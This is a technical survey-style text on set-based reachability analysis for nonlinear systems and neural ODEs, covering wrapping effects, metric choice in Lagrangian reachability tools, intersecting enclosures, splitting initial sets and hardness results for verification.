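The trajectories are ellipses, and a full turn takes π time units. At t = π/4, a quarter turn, the deformation gradient F has rows (0, −1/2) and (2, 0). It maps the first axis to the second, doubling lengths, and the second axis to the first, halving them. A starting disc of radius r therefore becomes an ellipse with semi-axes r/2 and 2r, whose area is still πr². The norm of F is 2, so the Euclidean ball doubles in radius and has four times the area of the true set.

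This loss is temporary if the solver always computes F from the initial time. After half a turn F is −I, its norm is 1, and the ball fits the reachable set tightly again. But a solver that restarts from the latest ball every quarter turn doubles the radius each time, so after a full turn the radius is 16 times the original.

Bounding the states with the logarithmic norm in effect encloses them in a new ball at every instant. For this system, (J + Jᵀ)/2 has eigenvalues ±1.5, so the bound grows like e^(1.5t), a factor of 111 per turn, although ‖F‖ never exceeds 2. Balls therefore suffer from wrapping, as boxes do, when the flow stretches some directions and shrinks others.

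A different metric removes the growth. The quantity 4x₁² + x₂² is constant along each trajectory of this system, so if we measure distance with √(4x₁² + x₂²), the flow is a pure rotation and the stretching factor is always 1.

To change metrics in general, write M = AᵀA, so that the length of a vector v in the metric M is ‖Av‖. If A₀ describes the starting metric and A₁ the metric at time t, the stretching factor becomes

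Λ = the largest value of ‖A₁FA₀⁻¹‖ over all F in the interval matrix

The same mean value argument applies. Cyranka and colleagues proved it for any choice of the two metrics, so a bad choice loosens the enclosure but leaves it sound.

Fan and Mitra give a similar example, in which J has rows (0, 3) and (−1, 0). With ordinary distance, their bound grows like e^t. After a change of coordinates y = Px that turns the trajectories into circles, the bound stays at √3 times the starting distance. The factor √3 is the condition number ‖P‖·‖P⁻¹‖, which comes from converting into the new metric and back. A solver that converts back after every step multiplies its bound by √3 each time, so ten conversions would enlarge it by a factor of 243. Fan and Mitra therefore keep one coordinate change for several steps.

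*Geometric Reachability for Attitude Control Systems via Contraction Theory* (2025) treats rotating bodies. At each step it searches for a good contraction rate and a new metric, and uses an inclusion condition to relate the balls of the old and new metrics.

Cyranka and colleagues measured how much the metric matters by running LRT a second time with ordinary distance throughout. The table gives the enclosure's final volume divided by its initial volume.

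| Model (dimension) | Metric chosen by LRT | Ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (2) | 0.000077 | blew up |
| Van der Pol oscillator, time reversed (2) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.45 |
| Lorenz system (3) | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Polynomial system (12) | 5.25 | 19.4 |

The comparison is fair because both columns come from the same program. The Lorenz system is chaotic, so its trajectories actually separate, and the choice of metric determines only how much extra growth the bounds add to that separation.

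### The metric that minimises volume

LRT and LRT-NG choose the metric by different criteria. LRT looked for the A₁ that minimises

‖A₁FA₁⁻¹‖

with the same metric at both ends of the step. At first it solved a numerical optimisation problem for this in more than two dimensions. Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability*, found a formula. The matrix A₁FA₁⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as F for every A₁, and the norm of a matrix is never smaller than its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. This minimum is reached if the columns of A₁⁻¹ are the eigenvectors of F. When the eigenvalues are complex, the program uses an equivalent real matrix.

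The proof is correct, but a small value of ‖A₁FA₁⁻¹‖ does not guarantee a small enclosure. Gruenbacher and colleagues call the formula "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem". Suppose a flow leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second by a factor of 100. The eigenvectors of F lie along the axes, so the formula returns Euclidean distance, and the minimal factor is 1. If the starting set is a disc, the enclosure is a disc of the same radius, while the true set is an ellipse with a hundredth of the area.

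LRT-NG minimises the volume of the enclosure directly. Its metric is

A = A₀F⁻¹

where F is the deformation gradient at the centre. To see why no other choice does better, let A be any invertible matrix and write G = AFA₀⁻¹. Suppose for the moment that F is the same for all starting states. The radius in the new metric is then ‖G‖δ₀. The matrix A turns the ellipsoid into an ordinary ball of this radius and multiplies volumes by |det A|, so

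volume = C·(‖G‖δ₀)ⁿ/|det A|

where C is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. The determinant of G is, up to sign, the product of its n singular values, the factors by which G stretches n perpendicular directions. None of them exceeds ‖G‖, so ‖G‖ⁿ is at least |det G|, which equals |det A|·|det F|/|det A₀|. Therefore

volume ≥ C·δ₀ⁿ·|det F|/|det A₀|

The right-hand side does not contain A. If A = A₀F⁻¹, then G is the identity, so its norm and determinant are both 1 and the volume equals this lower bound. The bound is also the volume of the starting ellipsoid's exact image under F, so the enclosure is exact for a linear flow.

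In the example with F having rows (0, −1/2) and (2, 0), and with A₀ = I, the metric is M = (F⁻¹)ᵀF⁻¹, which has 4 and 1/4 on its diagonal. The enclosure is

4x₁² + x₂²/4 ≤ r²

This is the true ellipse, with semi-axes r/2 and 2r. The eigenvector formula again gives the metric √(4x₁² + x₂²). A ball in that metric needs radius 2r to contain the starting disc, so the resulting ellipse has semi-axes r and 2r and twice the true area.

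For a nonlinear network, F varies over the starting ball, and the theorem covers only its value at the centre. With LRT-NG's metric and A₀ = I, the stretching factor is the largest norm of F(c)⁻¹F(x), so it measures how much gradients elsewhere in the ball differ from the one at the centre. The factor is close to 1 when the starting ball is small, but a different metric might give a smaller ellipsoid when the ball is large.

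The solver can update the metric at each step. If F̂ is the gradient over the latest step alone, the new A is the old A times F̂⁻¹. Equivalently, A⁻¹ becomes F̂A⁻¹, which is how the parallelepiped method updates its frame. The shape turns and stretches with the linearised flow, and at the centre the change of metric doesn't inflate the bound. The original LRT could inflate it much more when it changed metrics. On a periodically forced Van der Pol oscillator, Cyranka and colleagues saw the volume jump during some early steps because the new coordinates differed greatly from the old ones.

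### Moving the centre without wrapping it

The centre trajectory also needs guaranteed bounds, because a solver computes its position with truncation and rounding errors. LRT enclosed the centre in a small box and carried this box forward, so the box was subject to wrapping.

The effect can be decisive on systems that contract strongly. For the same forced oscillator, the LRT paper reports a final volume 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² times the initial one. The starting set was 0.002 wide, so the final set would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ wide. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic cannot locate the centre that closely. The uncertainty about the centre therefore matters more than the radius, and a volume that ignores this uncertainty means little.

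LRT-NG restarts from a point after each step. It encloses the end of the step in a small box, takes the midpoint as the new centre, and adds the possible error to the radius. Let σᵢ be a bound on the distance between the true centre trajectory and the midpoint after step i, and let εᵢ be the radius of the latest box, both measured in the current metric. Then

σᵢ = Λσᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ, with σ₀ = 0

During one step, the flow can stretch the old error by a factor of at most Λ, and the new box adds at most εᵢ. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most Λ times the old error, plus εᵢ. Λ covers only this step and has to hold only in the small region around the centre where the error can lie. The full radius is δ₀ multiplied by the stretching factor since the start, plus σᵢ.

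Errors of this kind can still build up. With Λ = 1.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸ in every step, a thousand steps give

σ = 10⁻⁸ × (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1)/0.01 ≈ 0.021

This is about a fifth of the half-width of the two-neuron starting box. With Λ = 1, the total would be 0.00001. LRT-NG's metric helps because it makes the one-step factor equal to 1 at the centre, and the region around the centre is tiny.

*Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone Lagrangian Reachability Tool* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues, 2019) describes, as work in progress, an intermediate version that already restarted from midpoints. Between changes of metric, however, the published algorithm adds up the errors without multiplying the earlier ones by the factor Λ from the recursion. In the example, this gives 0.00001 where the guarantee requires 0.021, so the ball could miss reachable states.

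The volume-minimising metric shares a weakness with the parallelepiped method. Suppose again that a flow shrinks only one direction, by a factor of e^(−t). At time 20, an ellipse that started as a disc of radius 0.1 has a short semi-axis of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. An error of 10⁻⁸ in this direction has length 4.85 in the metric. Adding it raises the radius from 0.1 to 4.95, so the ellipse grows by a factor of almost 50 in both directions, including the one where an error of this size would be harmless.

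### Where interval arithmetic remains

Bloating removes wrapping completely only if F is the same for all starting states and arithmetic is exact. For a network, the solver has to enclose F and use interval arithmetic again in three places.

The solver can evaluate the Jacobian with intervals only over a box, so at each step it draws a box around the current ellipsoid. Cyranka and colleagues show a tilted ellipse of area 0.48 from one of their experiments, where the metric has rows (7, −9.5) and (−9.5, 19). The tightest rectangle around it has area 0.61 when aligned with the ellipse's own axes, but 1.08 when aligned with the coordinate axes, as the solver's box is. The next step still starts from the ellipsoid, whereas a method that carries boxes forward would start from the box. But the extra states in the box can widen the range of the Jacobian, which widens the interval matrix and so enlarges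 the next ellipsoid and its box.

Next, the solver multiplies the interval matrix for each step by the one accumulated so far. Repeated products of interval matrices wrap in the same way as repeated boxes. The 2019 tool therefore stores the accumulated matrix as an exact midpoint plus a deviation, and keeps the deviation in a rotating frame with Lohner's QR method, which LRT-NG also uses. The 2019 tool uses the logarithmic norm here too, to find the first rough enclosure of F within a step.

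The last loss comes from taking the norm over an interval matrix, which lets each entry vary on its own and so contains many matrices that are not the gradient at any starting state. In the two-neuron example, the true gradients after a full turn have norms up to about 1.03. The tightest interval matrix around them contains matrices with norms up to about 1.08, slightly worse than the 1.07 from the logarithmic norm. If the solver replaces the starting disc with the square around it before computing the gradients, the largest norm rises to about 1.13. The radius would then be 0.16 instead of 0.146, even without error from the time steps.

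These losses grow with the size of the starting set. Cyranka and colleagues observed that with a large initial ball, the overestimated stretching factor tended to make LRT's enclosures worse than those of Flow* and CAPD, a solver based on Lohner's method.

Gruenbacher and colleagues, in their paper on stochastic guarantees, list LRT and C2E2 among the methods with a wrapping effect, and a method based on simulation and matrix measures (also called logarithmic norms) among those without. But that method does have a wrapping effect if the term includes every loss from using a shape that does not fit. With ordinary distance, a method based on the logarithmic norm would still inflate the bound in the elliptical example 111-fold per turn.

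A ball at the end of each step also does not bound the states reached during the step. Fan and Mitra cover these by enlarging the convex hull of two successive simulated sets by the larger of the two radii. The original LRT used boxes from CAPD, which are valid but coarse. The 2018 version enlarges the ball from the start of the step until it contains every state reached during the step, and confirms this with an automated solver for logical constraints over real numbers.

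High dimension is a further obstacle, even before the first step. The smallest ball around a box of half-width r in n dimensions has radius r√n. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this is 28r, so a ball around the box of permitted perturbations lets any single pixel change 28 times as much as the box does. The deformation gradient for such a state would have 614,656 entries, each an interval.

In low dimensions, the easiest of these losses to reduce is the one from enclosing the ellipsoid in a box. LRT-NG reduces it by intersecting the ellipsoid with a second bound, a Euclidean ball, before computing the box.

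## Intersecting two enclosures to tighten the bound

Suppose a solver has computed two enclosures, A and B, for the same starting states and the same moment. Every reachable state lies in both A and B, so A ∩ B is also an enclosure. This holds for any number of enclosures of any shape. The intersection also helps check the software. At least one state is reachable, so if the intersection is empty, at least one of the two bounds must be wrong.

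### An ellipsoid cut by a ball

In LRT-NG, Gruenbacher and colleagues use both Euclidean balls and ellipsoids, which earlier work on bloating treated as alternatives. The argument that gives the radius holds in every metric, so the solver can compute one interval matrix for the deformation gradient F and take two norms of it. One norm gives an ellipsoid in the volume-minimising metric, and the other gives a Euclidean ball. Every reachable state lies in both. The lemma centres both sets on the true centre trajectory, but the tool only approximates that trajectory, so each radius has to include the centre error, measured in that set's metric.

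If F were the same for all starting states and known exactly, the cut would be pointless. The ellipsoid would be the true image of the starting ball, and the Euclidean ball would contain it. In practice the solver knows only that F = F₀ + E, where F₀ is the midpoint of the interval matrix and E is an unknown error of bounded size. For a starting ball of radius r, the triangle inequality gives

ball radius ≤ (‖F₀‖ + ‖E‖)·r

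The ellipsoid's metric uses A = F₀⁻¹, so its stretching factor is the norm of F₀⁻¹F = I + F₀⁻¹E, which is at most 1 + ‖F₀⁻¹‖·‖E‖. This factor multiplies every semi-axis, and the longest one was ‖F₀‖r, so

longest semi-axis ≤ (‖F₀‖ + κ‖E‖)·r, with κ = ‖F₀‖·‖F₀⁻¹‖

The condition number κ is the ratio of the strongest stretch to the weakest. An error that is small compared with the long axis can be large compared with the short one. Because the ellipsoid has a single radius, it has to grow by the same proportion in all directions to cover that error. Its tips can therefore stick out of the ball even when its volume is much smaller than the ball's.

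In the quarter turn from the previous section, F₀ has rows (0, −1/2) and (2, 0), so ‖F₀‖ and ‖F₀⁻¹‖ are both 2 and κ = 4. If every entry is uncertain by ±0.05, ‖E‖ is at most 0.1. The ball then has radius at most 2.1r. The ellipsoid's stretching factor is at most 1.2, so its semi-axes are at most 0.6r along the first axis and 2.4r along the second. Its area is about a third of the ball's, but its tips reach 0.3r beyond the ball.

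The points (0.6r, 0) and (0, 2.1r) lie in both sets, so the tightest box around the intersection has half-widths 0.6r and 2.1r. The box around the ellipsoid alone has half-widths 0.6r and 2.4r, so using the intersection reduces the box's area by 12.5%. Part of this reduction comes from the looseness of the triangle inequality. If we maximise both norms exactly over the interval matrix, the ball has radius 2.052r, the ellipsoid has semi-axes 0.568r and 2.272r, and the reduction is 9.7%.

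### From the intersection to a box

The solver needs a box because it can bound the Jacobian only over intervals. For an ellipsoid with metric M = AᵀA, centre c and radius δ, the half-width in coordinate i is

δ·√((M⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

The ellipsoid is the set of points c + δA⁻¹z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Coordinate i of such a point differs from cᵢ by δ times the product of row i of A⁻¹ with z, which is at most δ times the length of that row. The squared length of the row is the i-th diagonal entry of A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ = M⁻¹, so the ellipsoid's half-width in coordinate i is δ√((M⁻¹)ᵢᵢ). For the tilted ellipse that Cyranka and colleagues drew, whose box had area 1.08, this formula gives half-widths of 0.667 and 0.405.

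If ρ is the radius of a ball with the same centre, a cheap bound on the intersection is

half-width in coordinate i ≤ min(δ·√((M⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), ρ)

Taking the smaller half-width in each coordinate is sound because the intersection lies in the box around each set, but the resulting box isn't always the tightest. If the ellipse with semi-axes 0.6r and 2.4r is rotated by 45°, its half-width is 1.749r in both coordinates. This is less than the ball's 2.1r, so the formula gives the ellipse's own box. But the ball cuts off the ellipse's tips, and the tightest box around what remains has half-width 1.682r and 7.5% less area.

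If only a box is needed, it can be computed from the rows of F without using the ellipsoid or the bounding ball. By the mean value argument, coordinate i moves away from the centre by at most r times the length of row i of F. In the unrotated example, this gives 0.553r and 2.051r. For any single F in the interval matrix, the image of the starting ball lies in both the ellipsoid and the bounding ball, so this box is never wider than the tightest box around their intersection. A tool that starts from a Euclidean ball could therefore use the row lengths to bound the Jacobian and keep the ellipsoid and the bounding ball to describe the set.

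### How a small cut affects later steps

A tighter box narrows the interval Jacobian, which lowers the next stretching factor. Gruenbacher and colleagues stress that this shrinks all later enclosures as well as the current one.

Suppose the second coordinate feeds a tanh neuron and r = 0.25. The cut lowers the half-width of that coordinate from 0.6 to 0.525. If the coordinate's range is centered on zero, the slope of tanh then lies in [0.768, 1] instead of [0.711, 1], which is about 20% narrower. Over a step of 0.1, the uncertainty that this neuron adds to an entry of the one-step gradient falls from about ±0.0145 to ±0.0116. Near zero, the slope falls below 1 by about the square of the distance from zero, so when the box is narrow, shrinking it by a small percentage shrinks the Jacobian's interval by almost twice that percentage.

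The published results make it hard to tell how much the intersection tightens the bound. In Gruenbacher and colleagues' plot of the Van der Pol oscillator between times 3.4 and 5, the tube with intersections is visibly tighter than the one with ellipsoids alone. Their table of volumes compares complete tools, so it doesn't separate the effect of the intersection from the effects of the new metric and the new treatment of the centre.

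In *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, Harapanahalli and Coogan let the metric vary continuously and optimise it over the whole horizon, but they still need to enclose the current set in a box before they bound the Jacobian. Intersecting that box with a second enclosure would help tighten their bound too.

### A box and a disc in the two-neuron example

After a full turn of the two-neuron network, the disc from the logarithmic norm (radius 0.151) lies well inside the box carried forward in short steps (half-width 4.68), so the intersection is the disc.

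Until about time 0.35, the box bounds the coordinates more tightly than the disc does. At time 0.2, for example, the box has half-width 0.122 and area 0.0596, and the disc has radius 0.1417 and area 0.0631. The disc cuts off the corners of the box, leaving an intersection of area 0.0554, compared with 0.04 for the true set. A solver that computes both enclosures doesn't need a switching time chosen in advance.

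The disc can also slow the growth of the box if the solver applies it during the step. Without the disc, the right-hand edge of a box of half-width b moves outwards at speed tanh(b), because x₂ might be as low as −b. But if every reachable state lies in a disc of radius R, then |x₂| is at most √(R² − b²) on this edge. The edge therefore moves at a speed of at most tanh(√(R² − b²)), and it stops when b reaches R.

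### Conserved quantities and invariant regions

The same idea works with a conserved quantity in place of the disc. In the two-neuron example, V = ln cosh(x₁) + ln cosh(x₂) never exceeds 0.00998. On the edge x₁ = b this gives

ln cosh(x₂) ≤ 0.00998 − ln cosh(b)

The edge stops at b ≈ 0.1415, the true maximum, so the box proves that x₁ never reaches 0.15 over any horizon. During the first eighth of a turn, the box is almost exactly the tightest one around the true set. After that it stays at its full size, while the tightest box shrinks and grows again as the set turns.

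Shen (2019), in *Advances in Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, developed a general method of this kind. The method gives each end of each coordinate's interval its own differential equation. At every moment, it removes the parts of each face of the box that violate a known equation before bounding the speed of that face. According to *Convex enclosures for constrained reachability tubes*, this line of work on conserved quantities goes back to Scott and Barton (2013).

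Shen tested the method on a predator–prey model:

x′ = u₁x(1 − y)
y′ = u₂y(x − 1)

The trajectories start at (1.2, 1.1), with uncertain rates u₁ between 2.99 and 3.01 and u₂ between 0.99 and 1.01. For any such rates, the quantity u₂(ln x − x) + u₁(ln y − y) stays constant along each trajectory. Plain interval bounds diverged after a short time. Using the conserved quantity to tighten them kept the bounds sharp up to time 10 and increased the computing time from 0.002 to 0.024 seconds. A Taylor model method gave very similar bounds in 0.59 seconds.

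Few trained networks have an exact conserved quantity, but the solver can instead use an invariant region, a set that no trajectory leaves once inside. If the region contains the starting set, it contains every later state, so the solver can intersect each enclosure with it. For the leaky two-neuron network, the earlier bound R′ ≤ −R + R³ is negative at R = 0.1415, so the disc around the starting box is invariant. Intersecting each enclosure with this disc keeps the box's half-width below 0.142 at all times, whereas without the intersection it settles at 1.915.

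Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, certify such regions for systems with neural controllers by checking that the flow points inwards on every face. A box doesn't always work. If x₁ is a position and x₂ its velocity, then x₁′ = x₂, and at the corner (1, 1) the position increases whatever force the controller applies. With the force −2x₁ − 3x₂, however, the parallelogram

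|2x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1/2, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1/2

is invariant, because the two combinations decay at rates 1 and 2.

The solver may intersect its enclosure only with a region proved invariant for the network itself. For example, a neural ODE trained on measurements of a frictionless pendulum conserves the pendulum's energy only approximately. Intersecting the enclosure with a region that assumes exact conservation could remove states the network reaches, making the enclosure unsound.

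### Extra directions as extra enclosures

A solver can also create its own constraints by bounding a combination such as x₁ + x₂ as if it were a third variable. This confines the states to an additional strip, and the intersection of all the strips is a polygon. If both coordinates lie in [−1, 1] and x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.2, then x₂ is at most 0.2 on the edge x₁ = 1, so that edge moves more slowly in a rotating system.

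With N strips at equal angles, the set is a regular polygon with 2N sides. If its sides are at distance d from the centre, half a side has length d·tan(π/(2N)). For a pure rotation and very short steps, this is also the highest speed at which a side moves outwards, so d grows by a factor of e^(2π·tan(π/(2N))) in a full turn.

| Strips | Shape | Growth in a full turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | square | 535 |
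| 4 | octagon | 13.5 |
| 8 | 16-sided polygon | 3.5 |

In *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) found a similar trend on the Van der Pol oscillator. The final bound had size 29.41 with two extra directions, 4.78 with four and 1.66 with six. The tightest way to combine the strips is to solve a linear program for each end of each interval, which gave 1.32 with six directions but took 23.6 seconds. Their faster rule, which took 0.03 seconds, rewrites the equations between the variables, for example x₁ = (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, evaluates them with intervals and intersects the results. *linrax* (2025) uses linear programs again, with a solver that runs inside the same compiled code as the rest of the calculation.

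Gould and colleagues also proved that adding a direction never loosens the refinement of a given box. Each new direction adds an equation and leaves the earlier ones in place, so it can only shrink the box further or leave it unchanged. Refinement does add computing time. In a test with a line of twelve vehicles that had to avoid an obstacle, the refined bounds proved safety and the plain ones did not, but the calculation took 35 seconds, compared with 13 for CORA's zonotopes.

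Shen and Gould and colleagues integrated the equations for their bounds with ordinary numerical solvers, so their published numbers leave out the solver's own error. A fully validated method would have to add it.

### Bounds from partial networks

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, applied intersection to feedforward networks. The method first bounds the network's derivatives over a box of inputs. If a derivative has a fixed sign, the output is lowest and highest at the ends of that input's interval. If the sign can change, the method adds a correction proportional to the interval's width.

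A user can apply this to the whole network at once or to one layer after another, and neither is always better. Consider the small network

y = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)

For x in [−0.1, 0.1], y lies between 1.517 and 1.523. Bounding the network layer by layer gives a looser interval, [1.433, 1.601], because this method does not account for both neurons having the same input. Bounding the network as a whole gives [1.491, 1.543]. For x in [−2, 2], the layer-by-layer bound is tighter, at [−1.53, 2.00]. The whole-network bound is [−3.73, 4.20] because the derivative now ranges over almost [−1, 1].

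Meyer's algorithm computes bounds for every block of consecutive layers. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such blocks, or six for L = 3. For each layer, the algorithm intersects the bounds from all blocks that end there and uses the result as the input to later blocks. Every block gives a sound bound, so the intersection is also sound.

The intersection was strictly tighter than plain interval propagation on 71% to 79% of 10,000 small random networks, depending on the activation function. It was never strictly tighter on 1,000 large random networks, which had five to ten layers and at least 500 inputs. Size alone can't explain this, because the bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter on three trained digit classifiers with 784 inputs. For large tanh networks, a likely reason is that all the bounds already fill the range [−1, 1]. The method took 15 to 69 seconds per image on the classifiers,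 compared with about 0.02 seconds for plain intervals.

Meyer's method gave strictly tighter bounds than CROWN, which bounds a network between affine functions, on 12% of the small ReLU networks and looser bounds on more than half. Both methods are sound, so a user could intersect their results too. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) proposes an architecture that avoids the search over blocks, because two forward passes give the enclosure.

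The same idea applies to neural ODEs, with time steps in place of layers. The solver can bound the state at time t both directly from the initial set and from enclosures at earlier times, then intersect the results. In the elliptical example of the previous section, this would avoid the 16-fold growth of the restarted Euclidean ball.

### When the intersection gains nothing

If one set contains the other, intersecting them gives no tighter bound than the smaller set alone. This happens with the ellipsoid and the ball when F is known exactly. Intersecting them also helps little when the flow is close to a rotation, because κ is then close to 1 and the two sets have almost the same shape.

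Intersecting two enclosures also helps little if both lose accuracy for the same reason. In the two-neuron example, a second-order and a fourth-order solver that both enclose the states in a new box at every short step will each end near 4.68, and so will their intersection.

Finally, the intersection may remove only states that don't affect the safety proof. In the quarter-turn example, the ball removes only states with |x₂| > 2.1r. If the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 0.58r, we cannot prove safety with the ellipsoid of semi-axis 0.6r, whether or not we intersect it with the ball.

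### Why storing the result can bring wrapping back

The intersection of an ellipsoid and a ball is generally neither an ellipsoid nor a ball, so a solver that stores only one simple shape has to enclose the intersection in a new one. Re-enclosing it can undo the whole gain. In the quarter-turn example, the rectangle with corners at (±0.424r, ±1.697r) lies in both sets, because its corners are on the ellipse and 1.749r from the centre. The smallest ellipse around this rectangle is the original one, with semi-axes 0.6r and 2.4r. The intersection contains the rectangle and lies inside the original ellipse, so its smallest enclosing ellipse is also the original.

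Redrawing the disc around the box at each step gives a looser bound than carrying the disc forward. In a pure rotation, take the square of half-width 0.1 and the disc of radius 0.1414 around it. After an eighth of a turn, both enclosures give a box of half-width 0.1414. If the solver then replaces the disc with a new one around this box, the new disc has radius 0.2, and after another eighth of a turn the box has half-width 0.2. Repeating this every eighth of a turn makes the bound grow 16-fold per turn, as it did without the disc.

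Splitting the variables into groups causes a similar loss, as *Divide and Conquer* (2017) explains for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Suppose the reachable states satisfy x₁ = x₂, with both between −1 and 1, and an invariant requires x₁ ≤ 0.5. Then x₂ ≤ 0.5 as well. A solver that stores the two coordinates separately cuts the interval for x₁ to [−1, 0.5] but leaves the interval for x₂ at [−1, 1].

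LRT-NG computes the radii of both the ellipsoid and the ball from the original starting set, rather than restarting from their intersection. It uses the box around the intersection only to bound the next Jacobian.

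## Splitting the initial set and training the network for tighter bounds

If an enclosure is still too wide, the solver can split the starting box into smaller boxes, bound the states reachable from each, and take the union of the results. The union is sound because every starting state lies in at least one of the smaller boxes. A developer who can still change the network can also train it so that its bounds stay tight.

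### How many pieces a proof needs

In the linearised two-neuron example, drawing a new box at every short step widens any box by a factor of about 535 per turn. Cut a starting box of half-width r into N pieces per axis. The outermost pieces have their centres at r − r/N, so after one turn the union reaches

r − r/N + 535r/N = r + 534r/N

To keep the excess no larger than r, N must be about 535, which gives 535², or about 286,000, boxes. For two turns, the same accuracy requires about 8 × 10¹⁰ boxes.

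A safety proof can need even more boxes. In the earlier task, the unsafe states have x₁ ≥ 0.15 and the horizon is 7. By then each box has widened by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,097, and the states nearest the unsafe set are 0.009 away. The boxes around those states must therefore start with a half-width of at most 0.000008. If all the boxes are this size, the proof needs about 150 million of them.

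Most pieces can be larger. A piece that starts at the origin has a margin of 0.15, so it can be 17 times as wide and cover about 280 times the area. Sizing each piece to its own margin reduces the number of pieces roughly a hundredfold, to somewhat over a million.

A better set shape saves far more. Lohner's method with slope intervals narrowly fails to prove this property on the whole starting box, but succeeds with 16 pieces and very short steps. With re-boxing, the excess falls only in proportion to the width of a piece. It falls faster with Lohner's method because a narrower piece also has a narrower range of slopes.

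The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the dimension. Halving every side of a box once gives 4,096 pieces in 12 dimensions, and halving them again gives 16.8 million.

### Splitting only where the boxes grow

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split boxes during the calculation, and only where they grow too fast. They built the method for neural controllers, where a known equation moves the system and a network issues a new command at fixed times. Between two commands, the algorithm treats each box as follows:

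1. Advance the box through a small part of the interval, such as the first tenth, and measure the factor C by which its width has grown.
2. Extrapolate to the whole interval. After a tenth of the interval, the predicted growth is C¹⁰.
3. If the predicted width exceeds the user's limit, return to the start of the interval and halve the box along every axis. Otherwise, advance the box to the end.

The user limits how many times a box can be split. A second limit controls how many levels of pieces get new bounds on the controller. Pieces below those levels reuse the affine bounds of the larger box they came from, which saves time because bounding the controller is usually the slowest part.

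For a controller that acts continuously and a system without disturbances, the authors prove that the distance between the ends of a box and a true trajectory is at most

e^(ct)·w₀ + ℓη·(e^(ct) − 1)/c

Here w₀ is that distance at the start, η is the largest error in the controller's bounds, and ℓ measures how strongly the command affects the motion. The rate c is a logarithmic norm of the equations that move the ends of the box. Splitting lowers w₀, and recomputing the controller's bounds lowers η. A piece can also have a smaller c than the whole box, because it covers fewer states.

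In the linearised two-neuron example, c is 1 everywhere, so there are no slow-growing boxes that the algorithm can leave unsplit. Every box doubles in width in 0.69 time units, so keeping the boxes at their original width takes about nine rounds of splitting per turn, or 4⁹ = 262,144 boxes. Splitting a box late also can't remove the excess it has already gained, because the pieces together still cover the whole box.

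The measured gains are moderate. On a vehicle model with four state variables, adaptive splitting gave a final volume of 0.787 in 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.803 in 4.3 seconds for splitting only at the start. On a simpler system, a position controlled through its acceleration, adaptive splitting reduced the final area from 0.0090 to 0.0075 and the time from 1.47 to 0.83 seconds. The vehicle test used Euler steps of 0.01, and its bounds do not include the error from those steps.

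In a neural ODE, the solver needs the network's bounds at every step instead of once per command. Reusing a larger box's bounds for the smaller boxes it is split into would still save time, but Harapanahalli and colleagues report no test on a trained neural ODE.

### Hardness results in dimension five

Some of this computation may be unavoidable. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) construct a ReLU network with four coordinates that simulates a given Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, when applied repeatedly to its own output.

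Two coordinates store the machine's tape as numbers in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The tape 01, for example, becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.75, which moves the first digit in front of the point. The network reads this digit and subtracts it, leaving 0.75, which encodes the rest of the tape. A third coordinate is working memory.

A verification problem covers every state in a starting box, and most of these states do not encode a tape. To exclude them, the fourth coordinate becomes positive and stays positive once the machine reads an invalid digit. The target region requires this coordinate to be zero, so a trajectory reaches the target exactly when the machine accepts some valid tape.

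The authors transfer the result to neural ODEs under these assumptions:

- The state has five coordinates, and linear inequalities with rational coefficients define the starting and target regions.
- The rate of change f(x, t) is Lipschitz and piecewise affine. It also depends on time, changing only at whole-number times.
- The solver uses Lie–Trotter splitting, which advances different parts of the equation in turn, with a step of length 1.
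- The question is whether the solver's sequence of states enters the target within T steps. The true flow may do something else.

The problem's difficulty depends on how the input specifies T. If T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. If T is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm can exist. Without a limit on T, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers every case correctly.

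The published proof of this transfer has a gap. It relies on a lemma for leaky ReLU networks with invertible weight matrices. Such networks always map different states to different states, but the constructed network leaves accepting states fixed while moving other states into them.

Euler's method gives a similar result without the lemma. Let N be the original network with four coordinates and take the neural ODE x′ = N(x) − x. An Euler step of length 1 gives

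x + (N(x) − x) = N(x)

The same hardness results therefore hold for this equation under Euler steps of length 1, in dimension four and with a rate of change that doesn't depend on time. They don't cover the true flow, which moves towards N(x) without jumping there. Bournez and colleagues leave open the continuous case and neural ODEs that use tanh. They prove that verification with a small tolerance is NP-complete for ordinary tanh networks with layers of six neurons.

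They also conclude that the decline of exact verifiers over longer integration times is "an intrinsic complexity-theoretic phenomenon and not a solver artifact". The rotating square shows that this explanation does not hold in general. One matrix gives the square's exact position at any time, and checking its four corners is enough to decide whether it meets a half-plane. Yet its box grows rapidly under re-boxing and keeps its size under Lohner's method, so the growth comes entirely from the solver.

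The theorem shows that some networks are hard for every method, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular network is one of them. The two works the paper cites for the decline concern verifiers for ordinary feedforward networks. The paper also acknowledges elsewhere that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

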